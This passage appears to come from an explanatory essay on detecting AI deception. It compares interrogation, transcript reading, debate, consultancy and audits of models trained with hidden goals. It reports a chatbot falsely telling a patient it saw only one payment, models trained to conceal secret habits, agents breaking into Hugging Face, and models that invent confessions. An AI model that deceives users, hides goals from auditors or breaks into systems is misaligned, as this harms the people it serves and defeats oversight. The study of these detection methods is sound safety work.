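Other interviewers try to raise the suspect's mental load by asking for the story in reverse order, asking unexpected questions or encouraging the suspect to say more, on the theory that a liar has more to keep track of. Mac Giolla and Luke (2020), in *Does the cognitive approach to lie detection improve the accuracy*, combined studies of how well observers judge such interviews. Average accuracy was 60%, but fell to 55% (95% interval 49% to 61%) after a correction for publication bias. Observers who knew which cues to look for scored 75.8%, compared with 52.4% for those who didn't.

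*A critical look at meta-analytic evidence for the cognitive approach* (Levine, Blair and Carpenter, 2018) criticises an earlier, more favourable meta-analysis for mixing different outcome measures, exploiting unusual control groups and using unreliable data. The theory that lying takes more thought than telling the truth has also failed in places. In *A reverse order interview does not aid deception detection regarding intentions*, observers thought that people telling the truth about their plans were thinking harder than liars. Interviewing people in reverse order roughly doubled that gap, from 0.4 to 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. An observer who took visible effort as a sign of lying would have suspected the honest people more.

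This approach works poorly on language models, which don't get tired or nervous the way people do. A model can usually tell an invented story backwards as fluently as a true one. Models make more mistakes on harder questions, but honest models make those mistakes too.

Contradictions are more useful, because a model can contradict itself or a record. Repeating a question may not expose a contradiction, since a model can repeat its story word for word. But an evaluator, unlike a police officer, can save a conversation, restart it from the same point many times, and ask each copy of the model a different question. No copy knows what the others have said. The evaluator can also show the evidence to only half of the copies to see how much it changes their answers.

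### Interrogating a chatbot about its own actions

The patient who paid twice for her scan asks the hospital's chatbot for a refund, and it replies that it has checked her account and can see only one payment. The hospital's log shows that the chatbot opened her payment record a minute before replying and that the record listed two payments. The judge has this log, but the chatbot has not been shown it or told that the judge has it.

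She continues the same conversation so that the chatbot can still read the payment record. Without that text, the chatbot may be guessing about what it did, in which case a false answer would not be a lie.

She first asks the chatbot to describe everything it did to answer the patient, and lets it finish. She then asks more specifically which records it opened, what the payment record showed, and how many payments there were for the scan. She waits until it has committed to its answers before mentioning that the hospital keeps information about which records the chatbot opens. Finally, she shows it the log entry, with the time and the two payments, and asks it to explain any difference from its answers.

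| Before she shows the log | After she shows it | What this proves |
|---|---|---|
| "I opened the record and saw two payments" | Gives the same account | What it told the patient was false. It can read the record correctly now, but may have misread it then. |
| "I opened the record and saw one payment" | Corrects itself | It was wrong twice. It may have misread the record or lied. |
| "I never opened the record" | Admits opening it and gives a new reason | The denial was false, and the chatbot changed its story to fit the evidence. This points towards a lie, but a chatbot that had overlooked its own action would also correct itself. |
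| "I never opened the record" | Still denies it | Either the denial or the log is wrong, so she should check the log. |

None of these outcomes proves a lie by itself, because a lie requires the chatbot to have believed something else. To test what it believed, she can give the same record to fresh copies of the chatbot, with no patient waiting for a refund, and ask how many payments the record shows. If they all answer "two", a misreading becomes much less likely, but if some answer "one", the chatbot may be bad at reading records.

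She should also question the chatbot about patients it told the truth to. If it contradicts the log just as often in those conversations, contradictions aren't evidence of lying. She could also show some copies of the chatbot a log that falsely says it opened a particular record. If a copy admits to opening that record, it is agreeing with its questioner, so its other admissions would be weak evidence.

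### Questioning a suspect and reading the transcript

Researchers can use the Turing test to compare questioning a partner with reading someone else's conversation. In the test, a person exchanges text messages with an unseen partner and tries to tell whether it is a human or a machine. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) describes a "displaced" version, in which 109 students only read transcripts of conversations that other people had conducted. Each student read 50 transcripts from a pool of 500. Their accuracy was 48.6%, compared with 64.8% for the people who had asked the questions. The students judged the best GPT-4 chatbot to be human 78% of the time, but judged real people to be human only 58% of the time.

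The questioners came from social media and the readers from a university's psychology department, so the two groups may have differed in ability. The readers also couldn't see how long each reply took. They did better on shorter transcripts, but perhaps only because some questioners had stopped early once they felt sure.

Reading an interview is sometimes only slightly worse than conducting it. The students who watched the federal agents' interviews did nearly as well as the agents, because most of the cheaters had confessed on tape. If a skilled interrogator has already questioned the model, an evaluator may lose little accuracy by having other judges read the transcript.

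People can also be fooled when they question a model live. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat with a human and a machine side by side for five minutes, then choose which was human. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to act as an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture, people chose it over the real human 73% of the time. With a minimal prompt, they chose it only 36% of the time.

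Questioners made small talk in 61% of games, but the few who said something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its instructions were right most often. Verdicts were also among the most accurate when the questioner's stated reason was how the witness handled questions, for example that it always asked a question back. The same habit gave away the deceptive agent in RogueAI.

However, spotting a machine is different from spotting a lie. A chatbot may seem like a machine because it knows too much or never makes a typing error and still be completely honest, while one with a convincing human persona may lie only about being human. The woman with the tick box already knows she is talking to a machine, so the 73% doesn't measure how many of its lies she would miss.

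### Letting another model find the flaws

A judge who knows little about a subject may not think of the right questions, so researchers have tried debate, in which two models defend opposing answers and the judge chooses one. Supporters hope that exposing a falsehood is easier than defending it. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is right about half the time.

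Khan and colleagues compared the two methods in 2024. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. Debates between stronger models, by contrast, helped weaker judges. The debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) explains that debate can work in such tests by revealing evidence from the hidden passage.

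In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. They could question the models, which had reference sources to cite. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (61.4% before, 60.0% after).

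The consultancy results show what happens when people question a single adviser. Counts that Rahman and colleagues report make it possible to separate honest advice from false advice:

| The consultant's assigned position | Judges who agreed with it before | Judges who agreed with it after |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 84% |
| Incorrect | 39% | 63% |

Agreement rose by 22 points when the consultant was right and by 23 when it was wrong (the rounded figures in the table give 24). Three rounds of questioning made the judges more likely to believe the model but hardly better at telling when it was right. Their confidence was also misleading. Rahman and colleagues measured it with a Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the truth, where lower is better. Always saying 50% would score 0.25. Consultancy did worse, at 0.335, and debate did only slightly better, at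 0.231.

The most recent human study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), used ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each claim in three turns of up to 100 words each. Each participant judged only one debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the debate group and went from 51.3% to 48.8% in the consultancy group, though the consultancy group's change could easily be due to chance.

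The debate result is less impressive than it looks. The judges started below the 50% expected from guessing, because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to begin with a false belief. They may still have been guessing at the end, since the percentages imply about 92 judges, which gives the final score a 95% interval of about 48% to 68%. When the final question was about a related claim the models had not debated, the rise from 50.6% to 58.4% was not reliable. Carro and colleagues got their best result, 65.3%, from a weighted vote among several judges.

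*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also objects that consultancy does badly partly because researchers force the consultant to argue for a false answer half the time. A fairer comparison would let it choose which answer to defend. The forced version is still useful for evaluating honesty, because it shows how people cope with a model that is trying to mislead them.

Debate helps judges find the right answer to a question that someone has already asked. It doesn't show whether either model would have lied if it hadn't been assigned a side. If both debaters are copies of a model that is hiding something, they might both avoid mentioning it.

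### Searching for a planted goal

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to pursue a hidden goal and ask teams of investigators to find it. The researchers know the goal, so they can score the teams' answers. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, report that a team with the model's training data and its weights (the numbers that determine how it turns input into text) uncovered the goal, while a team that could only send the model messages and read its replies did not. The woman with the tick box has the same access as the team that failed.

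You can't tell from a comparison between two teams which resource made the difference. Goyal and colleagues trained a small neural network as an auditor to recognise lies by four language models. They tested it with different combinations of three resources: how much of each model it could see, how many labelled conversations it learned from and how large it was. They scored each combination by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

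| What the auditor could see | Labelled conversations | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Replies and word probabilities, at most | 3,000 | 0.90 |
| Also one layer of internal activity | 100 | 0.92 |
| Also one layer of internal activity | 3,000 | 0.98 |

Access to a single layer of the model's internal activity helped auditors as much as having more than 30 times as much data. Adding further layers or using a larger auditor added almost nothing on average. A developer reluctant to reveal everything could therefore give auditors most of the benefit by sharing one layer.

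But these figures apply to the kinds of lie the auditor had trained on, which the researchers had instructed the models to tell. On new kinds of lie, AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on average, even with full access and the most data. That is equivalent to a d′ of about 0.6, or an unbiased judge who is right 62% of the time. When a model gave a false answer to a user who had stated harmful intentions, the auditor performed near chance, and more access made it slightly worse. The auditor had probably learned to detect signs that a model had been told to lie, and the new lies lacked those signs.

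An auditor with access to a model's internal activity can also ask it questions. Cooney and colleagues asked models "Did you lie in the last message" and used a classifier to detect lies from the internal activity at the yes-or-no answer, rather than relying on the answer itself. On a collection of varied lies, the classifier's median balanced accuracy was 0.82. Asking whether the message had been honest or truthful instead gave 0.79, so the exact wording mattered little.

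Outside investigators seldom get this much access. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues note that they could address only seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. They also note that OpenAI could redact their report.

### Hidden goals that nobody planted

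Investigators who can only talk to a model may try to make it confess. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) tested this on 14 models in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*. The models came from AuditBench, a collection that other researchers had trained to have secret habits and then to hide them. One subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. The models admitted their habits in only about 4% of answers under an ordinary prompt and 22% under a prompt that forbade them to deny having a goal.

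Prasanna and colleagues then trained a second model, the student, to imitate each secretive model's answers to everyday requests. Under the two prompts, the students confessed in up to 16% and 65% of answers on average, respectively. They apparently learned the habit more readily than the secrecy. The method worked best when the student and the secretive model were made from the same original model. A much smaller student confessed in only 18% of answers under the stricter prompt.

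To test whether such confessions would help someone who didn't know the secret, the researchers used another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as a blind auditor. It read the answers and had to describe the hidden habit or conclude that there was none. Given three answers produced under the stricter prompt, it identified at least the topic of the habit 78% of the time for students and 38% of the time for the original models.

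The same auditor also examined models in which nobody had planted a habit, using 50 answers each time.

| Model without a planted habit | Prompt | Auditor correctly found nothing | Auditor reported a hidden habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student of an ordinary model | Forbade denying a goal | 18% | 82% |
| Ordinary model | Forbade denying a goal | 8% | 92% |
| Ordinary model | Milder encouragement to disclose | 49% | 51% |
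| Ordinary model | Gave it a fictional identity | 53% | 47% |

When a prompt required the models to state a goal, they invented one, usually that of keeping users engaged. One student of an ordinary model "admitted" that it wanted to replicate itself and gather as much data as possible. Unlike the innocent students in the quiz experiments, who never confessed to cheating, an innocent model may confess to almost anything if the prompt rules out a denial.

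Even if the auditor reported a hidden habit in every model that had one, such a report under the stricter prompt would be only 1.09 times (1/0.92) as likely for those models as for the ordinary one. An evaluator who gave a model a 10% chance of having a hidden habit should raise that estimate after such a report to at most 10.8% under the stricter prompt and 18% under the milder one.

A specific confession is better evidence than a vague one. For 12 of the 14 planted habits, the student of an ordinary model gave a matching confession in at most 1.5% of its answers. The exceptions were forming emotional bonds with users and self-promotion, which resemble the goals that models tend to invent. Its answers matched those habits 16.5% of the time, although students of the models that had them confessed in 97% or more of their answers. An auditor's report that a model withholds information from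 people who might harm animals is therefore more informative than a report that it wants to please its users.

Researchers could detect the false accusations only because they also tested clean control models, meaning models with no planted goal. If every model in an auditing game has a secret, an auditor who always reports one will never accuse an innocent model. The controls should have the same base model and the same kind of extra training as the suspects, and the auditor should not know which are which. Both groups should also get the same prompts, because changing the prompt alone raised the ordinary model's false-alarm rate from 47% to 92%. Even a clean model may have a hidden goal, since researchers can't rule out that ordinary training produced one.

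The blind auditor was an AI model, so human teams need to measure their own rate of false accusations. By the rule of three, a team that examined 30 clean models and accused none could be 95% confident that it would accuse fewer than about 10% of such models.
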